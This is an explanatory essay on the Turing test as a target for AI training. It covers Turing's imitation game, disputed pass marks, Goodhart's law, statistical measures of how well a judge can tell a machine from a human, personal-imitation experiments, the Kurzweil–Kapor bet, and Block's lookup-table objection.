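# "Indistinguishable from a human" as an objective: specifying human-likeness and using the Turing test as a target

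## The imitation game and the goal drawn from it

In the Turing test, an interrogator converses by text with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and must say which is the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think. The better a machine plays, the less reliably interrogators can tell it from a person. Researchers have since used the phrase "indistinguishable from a human" both as a standard for checking a finished system and as a target for training a system that does not yet meet it. Turing's paper is mostly about the first use.

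### How the game works

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described the imitation game as played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, questions them, and ends the game by declaring either "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator should ignore the man, but the man can type the same thing.

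Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He offered this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that settling the old question from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would require something like an opinion poll, which he found absurd.

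The standard is therefore a comparison between two error rates. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, stresses that the man-and-woman game is part of the scoring, although some commentators have dismissed it as a distraction. If interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in 30% of games, a machine that causes errors in 30% of its own games meets Turing's standard, even though interrogators still identify it 70% of the time. The standard would amount to literal indistinguishability only if men could imitate women so well that interrogators did no better than chance.

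Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. Because the machine takes the part of a man who pretends to be a woman, some readers have concluded that it must pretend to be a woman too. Copeland thinks this is unlikely, because Turing gives the part of B to a man later in the paper and spoke of a machine pretending to be a man in a 1952 radio discussion.

Turing wanted typewritten answers, ideally sent by teleprinter (a typewriter that transmits its text down a wire), so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. The arrangement also separates physical from intellectual abilities. Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players being questioned may boast freely about their strength or heroism, since the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. The questions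 can still range widely, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a chess endgame.

One of Turing's sample answers is wrong. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine programmed to play the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise unmask it. Playing the game well can therefore require a machine to perform worse than it could.

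Turing also saw that the best way to win might be something other than imitating a man. He thought any such effect was probably small, chose not to investigate the theory of the game, and assumed that the best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. This is a reasonable shortcut for a thought experiment about imaginable computers, but the assumption matters much more once somebody builds a machine by rewarding it for winning. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes a similar shift within the game itself, in which the machine's task is impersonation but the result depends only on whether one interrogator, who in Turing's words "should not be expert about machines", can tell the difference.

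### The forecast and the pass mark

The best-known numbers in the paper come from a different passage. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes of questions. This is a forecast about computing around the year 2000, and the passage doesn't make it the condition for passing.

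Many people have nevertheless read Turing's prediction as a criterion for passing. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that Turing set no strict threshold, but that later interpretations often cite roughly 67% to 70% correct identification. By that standard, the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed when it fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition, as its supporters announced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* rejects the claim, partly because the trial was very small, but more basically because the percentage, time limit and number of exchanges are adjustable settings that Turing fixed only for his prediction. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also distinguish the prediction from a criterion.

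Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he said in 1952 that a machine would need at least another 100 years to pass the unrestricted test. These forecasts are hard to reconcile if both describe passing the test, so he more likely had two levels of performance in mind.

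The pass mark is still in dispute. The same encyclopedia lists three approaches, which can be compared by win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Readers who treat Turing's forecast as the rule require a win rate of at least 30%. Others require the machine to do better than chance, which is 50%. A third group uses Turing's own comparison and requires the machine to mislead interrogators as often as a man imitating a woman does. A machine with a win rate of 35% would pass by the forecast and fail by the standard of chance, but judging it by Turing's comparison would require running the man-and-woman game as well. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that Turing didn't explicitly specify the 50% benchmark, the 70% benchmark or a duration. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026)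 use 50%, a modern choice but a sensible one for anyone who wants the word "indistinguishable" to be accurate. Their best systems reached or exceeded it.

### From a criterion to an objective

Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking. The criterion is behavioural, meaning that it concerns only what a system does, not how it works inside. He treated it as sufficient but not necessary. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and Turing conceded that a machine might likewise think in a way "very different from what a man does" and so lose the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. Asking it "Are you a machine?" would expose it, however intelligent it was.

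A sufficient condition is an odd goal, because a machine could have the quality people care about without meeting it. Early researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it as a goal anyway. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), they took Turing's proposal as a "definition" and a "strong criterion", and as a foundation for their problem of making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Turing varied the game freely, and the paper argues from this that he meant it as an illustration within a larger argument. However, he ended his own paper with a programme for building learning machines that could pass, so using the test as a target was not wholly foreign to him.

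Four terms help to distinguish the test from the target, and ambulance services in England illustrate them. A *criterion* is a standard that something either meets or fails. The ambulance services had to reach 75% of emergency calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. A *measure* is a recorded quantity, here the share of those calls reached within eight minutes. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want, which in this case was fewer deaths. The government justified the target with an estimate that it could save as many as 1,800 heart attack patients under the age of 75 each year. An *objective* is the quantity that effort, or training in the case of a machine, pushes up or down. The eight-minute share became an objective in earnest in 2002, when the government made it a key part of its published "star ratings" for ambulance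 services and put the jobs of failing chief executives at risk.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three services met the target in 2000–2001 and 26 out of 31 met it in 2004–2005. But in around a third of services, staff had "corrected" response times by hand, and one service's records showed a large spike at exactly eight minutes. The proportion of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied fivefold between services, so the same percentage could mean different things at different services. A common view among staff was that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving them counted as a failure. Still, most of the improvement seems to have been real. The health inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to reported performance, against improvements of up to 20%.

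Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control.

As the ambulances show, the law describes a tendency, and how far a measure degrades depends on how hard people try to raise it and what ways they have of doing so without improving the thing it measures. In machine learning this pressure is built in, because the measure is the target by definition. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a neural network means searching for parameters θ that reduce a cost function J(θ), a number for how badly the network is doing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that optimisation amplifies slight differences between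 what people say they want and what they really want.

People who use the imitation game may want a machine that is intelligent, or one that behaves like a human. Turing's criterion for either is a comparison of interrogators' error rates. The machine's win rate is a proxy measure, because it records interrogators' verdicts rather than human-likeness itself. The win rate becomes an objective when someone trains a machine to raise it, and Turing's assumption that imitating a man is the best way to win then needs an argument.

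### Why people want human-likeness

The oldest reason for aiming to pass the Turing test is that people take passing it as a sign of intelligence. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes how people disagree about whether language models have passed the test and about what follows if they have.

Jones and Bergen give a reason that does not depend on that dispute. They argue that the test measures "substitutability", or whether a machine could take a person's place in a conversation without anyone else in it noticing. A system that can do so might take over jobs and social roles that people now fill, and it might also be used for fraud or misinformation. Even a regulator who opposes building such a system has good reason to measure how close existing ones come.

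Other researchers want to simulate people. They give language models invented biographies to imitate sections of the population, or build "digital twins" of particular individuals from interviews, surveys or messages. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers a person's email as that person would, without the recipients noticing. A digital twin has to pass for a particular person, not just any human, and a simulation that is accurate for a population can still be wrong about each of its members. Wellyanto and colleagues cite research by Peng and colleagues in which twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person correlated only weakly with that person's responses (r = 0.20 across 164 outcomes).

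The last reason is safety: proponents hope that an AI that acts as a human would will not do what no human would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define the aim by its consequences: with the imitator in charge, events should unfold much as they would have if the human demonstrator had been acting the whole time. A drawback is that, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a system that learns purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates.

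These purposes call for different kinds of likeness. A stand-in has to pass as human to the people it deals with, while a simulation has to be accurate whether or not anyone is fooled. For safety, likeness matters most in rare, consequential situations, which rarely come up in a few minutes of small talk.

### The question of 2016

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues surveyed open problems in getting advanced AI to do what its operators intend. They thought it nearly impossible to write by hand an objective that captures everything people value, so they considered a one-sentence alternative: the system should act as a trusted human would have acted after a period of reflection. They argued that if a system optimised this correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had possessed the system's capabilities. The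 difficulty is turning the sentence into something a machine can optimise. A careless version might reward a system for operating on the trusted human's brain to find out what that person would have done.

The win rate is a flawed score for human-likeness because, above 50%, a higher rate no longer means a closer likeness. An exact copy of a human witness would win half of its games against humans. A machine that wins more than half therefore scores higher than the exact copy, though it cannot be a better imitation.

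Taylor and colleagues asked for something stricter. They wanted to know whether there is a measurable objective on which a system always scores higher the better it imitates a human.

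## What "indistinguishable from a human" leaves unspecified

The phrase "indistinguishable from a human" does not specify which human the system should imitate, and someone must decide this before writing down the score that Taylor and colleagues wanted. Someone must also choose the situation, the channel, the judge, how long the judge may look, what everyone stands to gain, what share of the candidates are machines, and the pass mark. The same machine can pass or fail depending on these choices.

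### How well a judge can tell

These choices are easier to compare with a number for how well a judge separates humans from machines. Suppose a judge J reads a transcript and answers "human" or "machine". The judge's *distinguishing advantage* is how much more often J answers "human" for real humans than for the machine:

Adv(J) = P(J answers "human" | human) − P(J answers "human" | machine)

The vertical bar means "given that the transcript came from a". A judge who is always right has an advantage of 1, and a judge who answers "human" at the same rate for human and machine transcripts has an advantage of 0. If half the transcripts come from humans, the judge is right with probability ½ + ½ Adv(J).

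In an early experiment by Jones and Bergen, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of conversations and real people for humans in 66%, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. The interrogators' advantage, which is the difference between these rates, was therefore about 0.16. They could tell GPT-4 from real people to some extent, even though they took it for a human about half the time.

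An advantage can also be negative, when a judge is wrong more often than right. Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, counts such a judge as able to discriminate. It defines the advantage in a forced choice as |2 × accuracy − 1|. In Jones and Bergen's later three-party games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular human character). They were therefore right in only 27% of games, an advantage of 0.46 by Brunet's formula. Reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time, so the interrogators could detect differences between the machine and the humans.

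Small differences add up over a conversation. Suppose humans make a typo in 10% of messages and a machine in 5%, and their messages are otherwise identical. A judge who sees one message does best to answer "human" if it contains a typo and "machine" if it doesn't. This judge is right about 10% of the humans and 95% of the machines, or 52.5% overall if humans and machines are equally likely.

If the judge sees 100 messages, and a typo in one doesn't change the chance of a typo in another, the best rule is to answer "human" at eight typos or more. About 79.4% of humans and 12.8% of machines make that many, so the advantage grows from 0.05 to 0.67 and the judge is right about 83% of the time. With 400 messages, the judge is right about 97% of the time.

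The judge also needs to know what to look for. A judge who wrongly believes that typos are a sign of a machine, and applies the same cut-off in reverse, will label the machine as human 87% of the time and real humans as human only 21% of the time.

### "No judge can tell" and "this judge cannot tell"

The typo counter is the best possible judge in this example because typos are the only difference. To find the best judge in general, fix the questions and write P(x) for the probability that a human produces the transcript x, and Q(x) for the probability that the machine does. Each transcript to which a judge answers "human" adds P(x) − Q(x) to the judge's advantage. The best judge therefore answers "human" wherever P(x) is larger than Q(x), and "machine" everywhere else. The advantage of this judge is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

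TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible transcripts. The factor of ½ corrects for counting the difference twice, since P and Q each add up to 1 and the total excess of P where P is larger therefore equals the total excess of Q where Q is larger. No judge can beat this number. In a live test the interrogator also chooses the questions, and different questions give different distributions, so "no judge can tell" requires a distance of zero under every possible line of questioning.

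Cryptographers often use a weaker requirement, under which two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if no judge with limited computing power can tell them apart. In the standard definition, the sources depend on a number n, such as the length of a secret key. For every judge whose running time grows no faster than some power of n, the judge's advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², and every higher power of 1/n as n grows.

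This standard can give a very different result from the total variation distance. For example, a program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A judge with unlimited time could check whether any seed produces a given string and would almost never be wrong, so the total variation distance from true randomness is very nearly 1. But if the program is good, no judge with a realistic amount of computing power does noticeably better than chance.

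Conversations have no natural equivalent of n. A workable version would set a budget for judges and require that no judge within that budget have an advantage above some small limit. This requirement is still much stronger than passing a test, because it covers every method within the budget, including ones nobody has thought of.

The claim that no judge can tell a machine from a human holds only if the machine produces each possible transcript exactly as often as humans do. Whether a particular judge can tell depends as much on what that judge notices as on how the machine and humans behave. A machine could defeat the typo counter by misspelling "the" in exactly 10% of its messages, but a judge who read the typos would catch it within minutes. Brunet suggests reporting results for both the typical judge and the best judge in a stated group, and treats the gap between them as informative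 in itself.

A less strict target is sometimes sensible. Someone who wants an assistant to answer routine email only needs the recipients to accept the replies, even if a statistician with ten years of the owner's correspondence could tell them from the owner's own. But the recipients' acceptance is then no evidence that the assistant behaves like its owner in ways they didn't check.

### Which human

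A machine that matches the average human may resemble hardly any actual human. Suppose the 10% typo rate comes from a population in which half the people make typos in 2% of their messages and the other half in 18%. A machine that makes typos in 10% of its messages matches this population perfectly on any single message. Over 100 messages, it will usually make about ten typos, which is too many for a careful typist and too few for a careless one. The best judge answers "machine" when there are five to 14 typos, and is right about 89% of the time. To pass as a random member of the population, the machine would have to pick one of the two typo rates at the start and keep to it.

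The choice of human can also make the task easier. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot in the disputed 2014 claim, posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. Judges forgive such a boy mistakes and gaps in knowledge that would give away a machine posing as an adult native speaker. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in the Daily Dot, objected that this persona was "effectively a restriction" on a test that its organiser had called unrestricted.

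Brunet separates three questions that people conflate when they talk about copying a person: whether a system behaves like one particular individual, whether it behaves like some human or other, and whether it has a life of its own, in which events have lasting consequences for it. Ordinary Turing tests address the second question, and an invented character can pass them without resembling any real person.

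Wellyanto and colleagues tested the first. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, the target and an impersonator, and must identify the target. Because all three know one another, a question about last year's birthday present would immediately reveal the target, so the players have to discuss an assigned problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In the first experiment, the interrogator and the target earned $5 each for a correct answer, and the impersonator earned $10 for a wrong one.

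Ten groups of three people first played without any machine. The interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which could easily happen by chance. Those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average. So under these rules, people often passed for someone they knew, and a machine could too without copying that person very deeply.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. They gave it his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, it also retrieved relevant passages from 434,085 messages in his conversations between 2013 and 2024. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was taking part. In one round, the system took the author's place against a friend who was pretending to be him, and interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 games. In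 another, it played against the author himself, and they chose it in 7 of 20 games.

A reader who wants the system to be more convincing than the author's friends might call 70% a pass, while one who wants it to match the author himself might call 35% a failure. With so few games, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50%. The opponent also wasn't the only difference between the two rounds, because by the later one both friends had already read the system's messages and the author was answering two chats at once. The experiment shows that the result depends on the comparison more clearly than it shows how good the system was.

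Several friends said that the system overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and the phrase "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One expected the author to push back when insulted, which the system never did. This may be partly because its instructions told it to stay on topic. Still, 14 of the 20 participants reported not suspecting that any player was an AI, including some who had correctly picked the author. A system can therefore fail to imitate a particular person in a conversation where it still passes as human.

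Even one named person offers several possible targets. An early version of the system that drew only on the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly with his family, was polite and reserved, while another that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. Brunet adds that people would not repeat their lives exactly if they started again from the same point, so a copy should match the range of things the person might have done, and how likely each was, but need not follow the person's actual path. Nobody can observe that range directly, because each person lives only once.

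### The setting, the judge and the pass mark

The first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991, shows how the conditions of a test can decide its result. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the rules required judges to keep to a set subject and to respond as they naturally would to another person. The organisers also chose the judges partly to avoid too much sophistication. A program with enough remarks about one subject can get through a polite conversation on it and fail at the first question about anything else. PC Therapist won the first three contests. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* points out that common sense at the time held that no program could pass the Turing test.

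The channel determines which differences the judge can observe. Wellyanto and colleagues' system took about 25 seconds to reply, with very little variation. The human players had a similar median of 26 seconds, but some much longer pauses raised their average to 35. None of the six participants who suspected an AI mentioned the timing. A program could probably have distinguished the system from the humans by the spread of the delays alone, but a judge given only a printed transcript could not have used the timing.

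The result also depends on how well the judge knows the person being imitated. Guo and colleagues' Individual Turing Test, cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. People who knew the volunteer ranked candidate replies by how plausibly the volunteer could have written them. Current imitation methods failed when these acquaintances were the judges but did far better with strangers.

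The length of the test and the rewards for effort can also reverse a result, although experiments rarely isolate them. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports an experiment with one small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, given a persona prompt. In the simple version, people chatted with one partner for two minutes for a flat $0.50, and 18 of 41 (44%) correctly identified it as a machine. In the other version, people talked to a human and the machine side by side for five minutes. The interrogator and the human witness each earned an extra $0.50 if the interrogator was right, and 22 of 31 interrogators (71%) were. With a pass mark of 50%, the model passed the first test and failed the second.

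The experiment cannot show which change mattered, because the researchers changed the length, format and pay together, and added a quiz to screen out inattentive participants. Every partner in the simple version was a machine, so the 44% is only how often people answered "machine". They might have answered "machine" just as often for real humans, and without human partners we cannot calculate their distinguishing advantage.

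Human witnesses also need a reason to try to seem human. In *Human or Not?*, a large online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023, some human players answered as they thought an AI would, according to the same paper. Such players make a machine look more human by comparison.

"How long" can refer to several quantities, and Brunet distinguishes the number of months, the number of exchanges, the judge's budget for questions and the variety of situations. Ten exchanges over six months may reveal that nothing ever happens to the system, while ten thousand in a week are more likely to catch it contradicting itself. Brunet conjectures that a system that knows its operators can reset it will, over long periods, stop resembling someone who has to live with the consequences of their actions. An earlier version of the framework called this a theorem, but Brunet withdrew that claim because an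 unused saved copy that the system doesn't know about has no effect on its behaviour. No experiment has yet tested the conjecture.

The verdict also depends on how common machines are among the correspondents. In the example with 100 messages, the best judge identifies 87% of machines when half of all correspondents are machines. If only one in 100 is a machine, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "machine" only when there is at most one typo, because otherwise a careful human is the likelier explanation. This judge is right about 99% of the time but misses 96% of the machines. The messages and their total variation distance are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to report the advantage as well as the accuracy.

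"Indistinguishable from a human" also doesn't specify a pass mark. GPT-4's rate of 49.7% would pass at 30% and narrowly fail at 50%, and it is far below the rate for real humans. If "pass" means "not significantly different from chance", the number of games matters too, because a developer could pass by running a very small test. In the 20 games between the system and the author it imitated, interrogators were right 13 times, but they would have had to be right at least 15 times to show a difference at the usual 5% level.

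### A bet that needed rules

Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to make most of these choices in advance because they had bet on the result. They staked $20,000 for charity on Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kurzweil later complained, in response to the claims about Eugene Goostman, that Turing "did not specify the rules". *A Wager on the Turing Test* (KurzweilAI, 2002) sets out the rules that he and Kapor agreed on. A three-person committee runs the test, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose.

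| Choice | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which human | Three people whom the judges don't know, with no genetic or machine enhancement | Age, education, first language |
| Situation and channel | Text by instant messaging; everyone may invent a life history | The detailed instructions to each participant |
| Judge | Three people, also without enhancement | Skill, and experience with AI |
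| Time | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | Whether the two hours are continuous |
| Incentives | Human witnesses and computer try to seem as human as possible | Any reward for judges or witnesses |
| Prior odds | Three humans and one computer | Whether a judge must name exactly one machine |
| Pass mark | At least two judges call the computer human, and its median rank for humanness equals or beats that of at least two human witnesses | How many of the "at least three" trials the computer must pass |

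The rules are far more demanding than a five-minute chat, since each trial takes 24 hours of interviews, but the target is still that these particular judges cannot tell the machine from a human. The ban on enhancement covers the use of machine intelligence on an external computer, so a judge could not run the transcripts through a detection program. Read strictly, it might also exclude people who routinely think with the help of a chatbot, a restriction that would have been minor in 2002 but is considerable now.

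The unspecified number of trials strongly affects a machine's chance of winning the bet. Suppose the judges cannot tell a machine from the human witnesses and rank all four candidates independently at random. The machine would then pass the ranking part of a single trial with probability 9/16, or about 56%, as would any of the human witnesses in its place. Over three trials, its chance of success on the ranking part is 92% if one pass is enough, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three, so even a perfect imitation would probably lose the bet under the strictest reading.

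The largest gap is how skilled the judges must be, because both men's arguments depend on it. Kapor argued that a machine without a body or human experience could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil argued that passing requires human-level intelligence if the judge is competent. Yet the rules only require the committee to appoint judges "using its best judgment". If one committee chose members of the public and another chose researchers who study language models, both would be following the rules, but they could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

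The bet's page showed no result in April 2026, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win. Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the bet because their interrogators had only minutes, while the bet's judges have two hours with each candidate. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asks users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether Kurzweil will win. By October 2025, its 525 forecasters gave him an 85% chance.

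## Does indistinguishable behaviour show intelligence?

Kurzweil argued that a machine would need human-level intelligence to convince a competent judge that it was human. Turing proposed the imitation game for a similar reason. According to Jones and Bergen, Turing suggested that if people cannot tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for calling the human intelligent and the machine unintelligent.

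The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sets this reasoning out as two premises and a conclusion. Splitting his second premise in two makes it easier to see where critics object:

1. If a machine passes the Turing test, it gave sensible replies during the test.
2. If it gave sensible replies during the test, it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator might say.
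3. If it has that capacity, it is intelligent.
4. Therefore, a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent.

"Sensible" here means up to the standard of human conversation. "Intelligent" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

### Are judges too credulous?

Passing the Turing test shows that a machine's replies were sensible only if interrogators notice replies that aren't. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block doubted that they do. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for keywords and ranks them by importance. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to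 ELIZA privately. Block thought it silly for the nature of thought to depend on how gullible people are. He also expected some judges to make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style.

Careless judging is a serious problem because a machine passes the test when interrogators can't tell it from a human. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford point out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that the imitation game is an experiment designed to find no difference, which psychology students learn to avoid. If interrogators find no difference, either there is none or they didn't look hard enough. Interrogators who toss a coin will give any machine a win rate of about 50%.

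One remedy is to include a program that interrogators ought to catch, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in only 23% of games, so they were not simply guessing. Many of those who did pick it thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so their mistake came from wrong assumptions about how machines behave rather than from naive trust.

Interrogators who reject ELIZA are not too credulous for the test to mean anything, but they may still miss subtler failures, just as a shopkeeper who spots photocopied banknotes may still accept a good forgery. A pass is much better evidence of sensible replies when the interrogators are skilled and have time to follow up on what they notice.

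### From a few conversations to a general capacity

A machine that types at random could, with extreme luck, produce an hour of good conversation, but we should not expect it to produce a second hour. Passing the test once therefore does not prove a general capacity, and no finite number of passes can prove it with certainty.

Shieber replies that near-certainty is enough, and compares the test to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, the region almost certainly covers at least half of the board. An examiner could similarly hold k conversations, chosen at random from all possible ones, and count how many the machine handles sensibly. Suppose that a "general capacity" means replying sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and that the examiner requires success in 75% of the sample. The probability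 that a machine without the capacity reaches this mark is then less than

e^(−k/16)

The formula gives a probability of about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. These are overestimates, and the exact probability for 100 conversations is at most about 1 in 3.5 million.

The weak point is the random choice of conversations. People who meet a stranger online tend to ask about work, hobbies and the weather, so their conversations cover only a small part of what a judge could test. A machine that is good at small talk could get through hundreds of such conversations and still be unable to follow an argument. Shieber notes that a judge who uses earlier answers to choose the next questions can do better than random sampling.

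### Block's table

Block mainly objects to inferring intelligence from the capacity to respond sensibly. He describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything for an hour but, in his view, has no intelligence.

The construction starts with every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of sequences is finite because people can type only finitely many strings of characters in that time. A large team of programmers keeps the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions at a teletype to please her nephew. They then record the surviving conversations on tape.

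When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are not evidence of his own talent.

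Block estimates the size of the table from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's test contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences. Block also mentions a smaller version, a branching tree with just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Both numbers far exceed the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

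Block doesn't think the size of his machine matters, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. One conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could ever build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes use "the Turing Test" to mean behavioural conditions that are supposed to logically guarantee intelligence, and that Block's machine is often said to be a knockdown objection to the test in this sense.

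The cognitive scientist Robert French, in *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (2000), objects that an interrogator could ask whether an invented word such as "splugpud" sounds pretty, and the table would have no answer. But Block allows for every string of characters that someone could type, so invented words add to the size of the table without leaving gaps in it.

A better objection is about where the table comes from. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the example must not depend on sentient beings who act out responses to every possible input. Block's programmers come close to doing this, so a critic can say that somebody did think about each reply, just earlier. Block answers that the recorded conversations could logically have come into existence without any programmers. This is enough to refute the definition, but it also shows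 how different the example is from any machine an interrogator might meet.

### How long could a table last?

Shieber agrees that Block's machine is conceivable, but asks how long a test it could pass in the actual universe. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, and so roughly doubles the size of the machine's lookup table. A machine that stores S bits can therefore only cover conversations of up to about log₂ S bits.

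To find an upper limit for S, Shieber imagines storing one bit in each of the smallest regions of space that physics allows, throughout the accessible universe. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit per character, so a table that filled the universe would cover roughly log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of conversation at a normal speaking rate. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 800 words, or four minutes.

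Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortens the longest test that any table could pass to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time signals take to cross the machine. A machine as big as the universe could not fetch its reply before the test ended. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could only pass a test of less than six seconds.

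The same arithmetic applies to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiments. It has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned), which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A plain table of that size would cover about 43 bits of conversation, or nine words. With a persona prompt, the model did about as well as the human participants in 15-minute conversations, so it cannot have looked up its replies in a complete table.

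This argument rules out only complete tables. Block suggested that a relatively small table and some tricks like ELIZA's might be enough to match ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* rejects appeals to "some vaguely imagined set of tricks", and it is fair to ask anyone who believes in such a hybrid how it would survive a long and searching test. But Shieber claims only that his argument defeats Block's, and he says that some other argument against the test might still succeed.

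Block anticipated that someone might add a size limit to the definition of intelligence, and said that doing so concedes his point, because the limit concerns what happens inside the machine. He is right that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it. Shieber shows that a conversation of a few minutes can reveal something about how the machine produces its replies, even though the interrogator sees only text.

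### The Chinese room

A limit on storage doesn't exclude a machine that produces its replies by simulating a person particle by particle. Block thought such a machine would arguably not be intelligent either. The best-known argument of this kind is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in written questions. The person follows the rules to copy out symbols, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker finds perfect. Searle argues that the person doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer producing such answers by running a program doesn't either.

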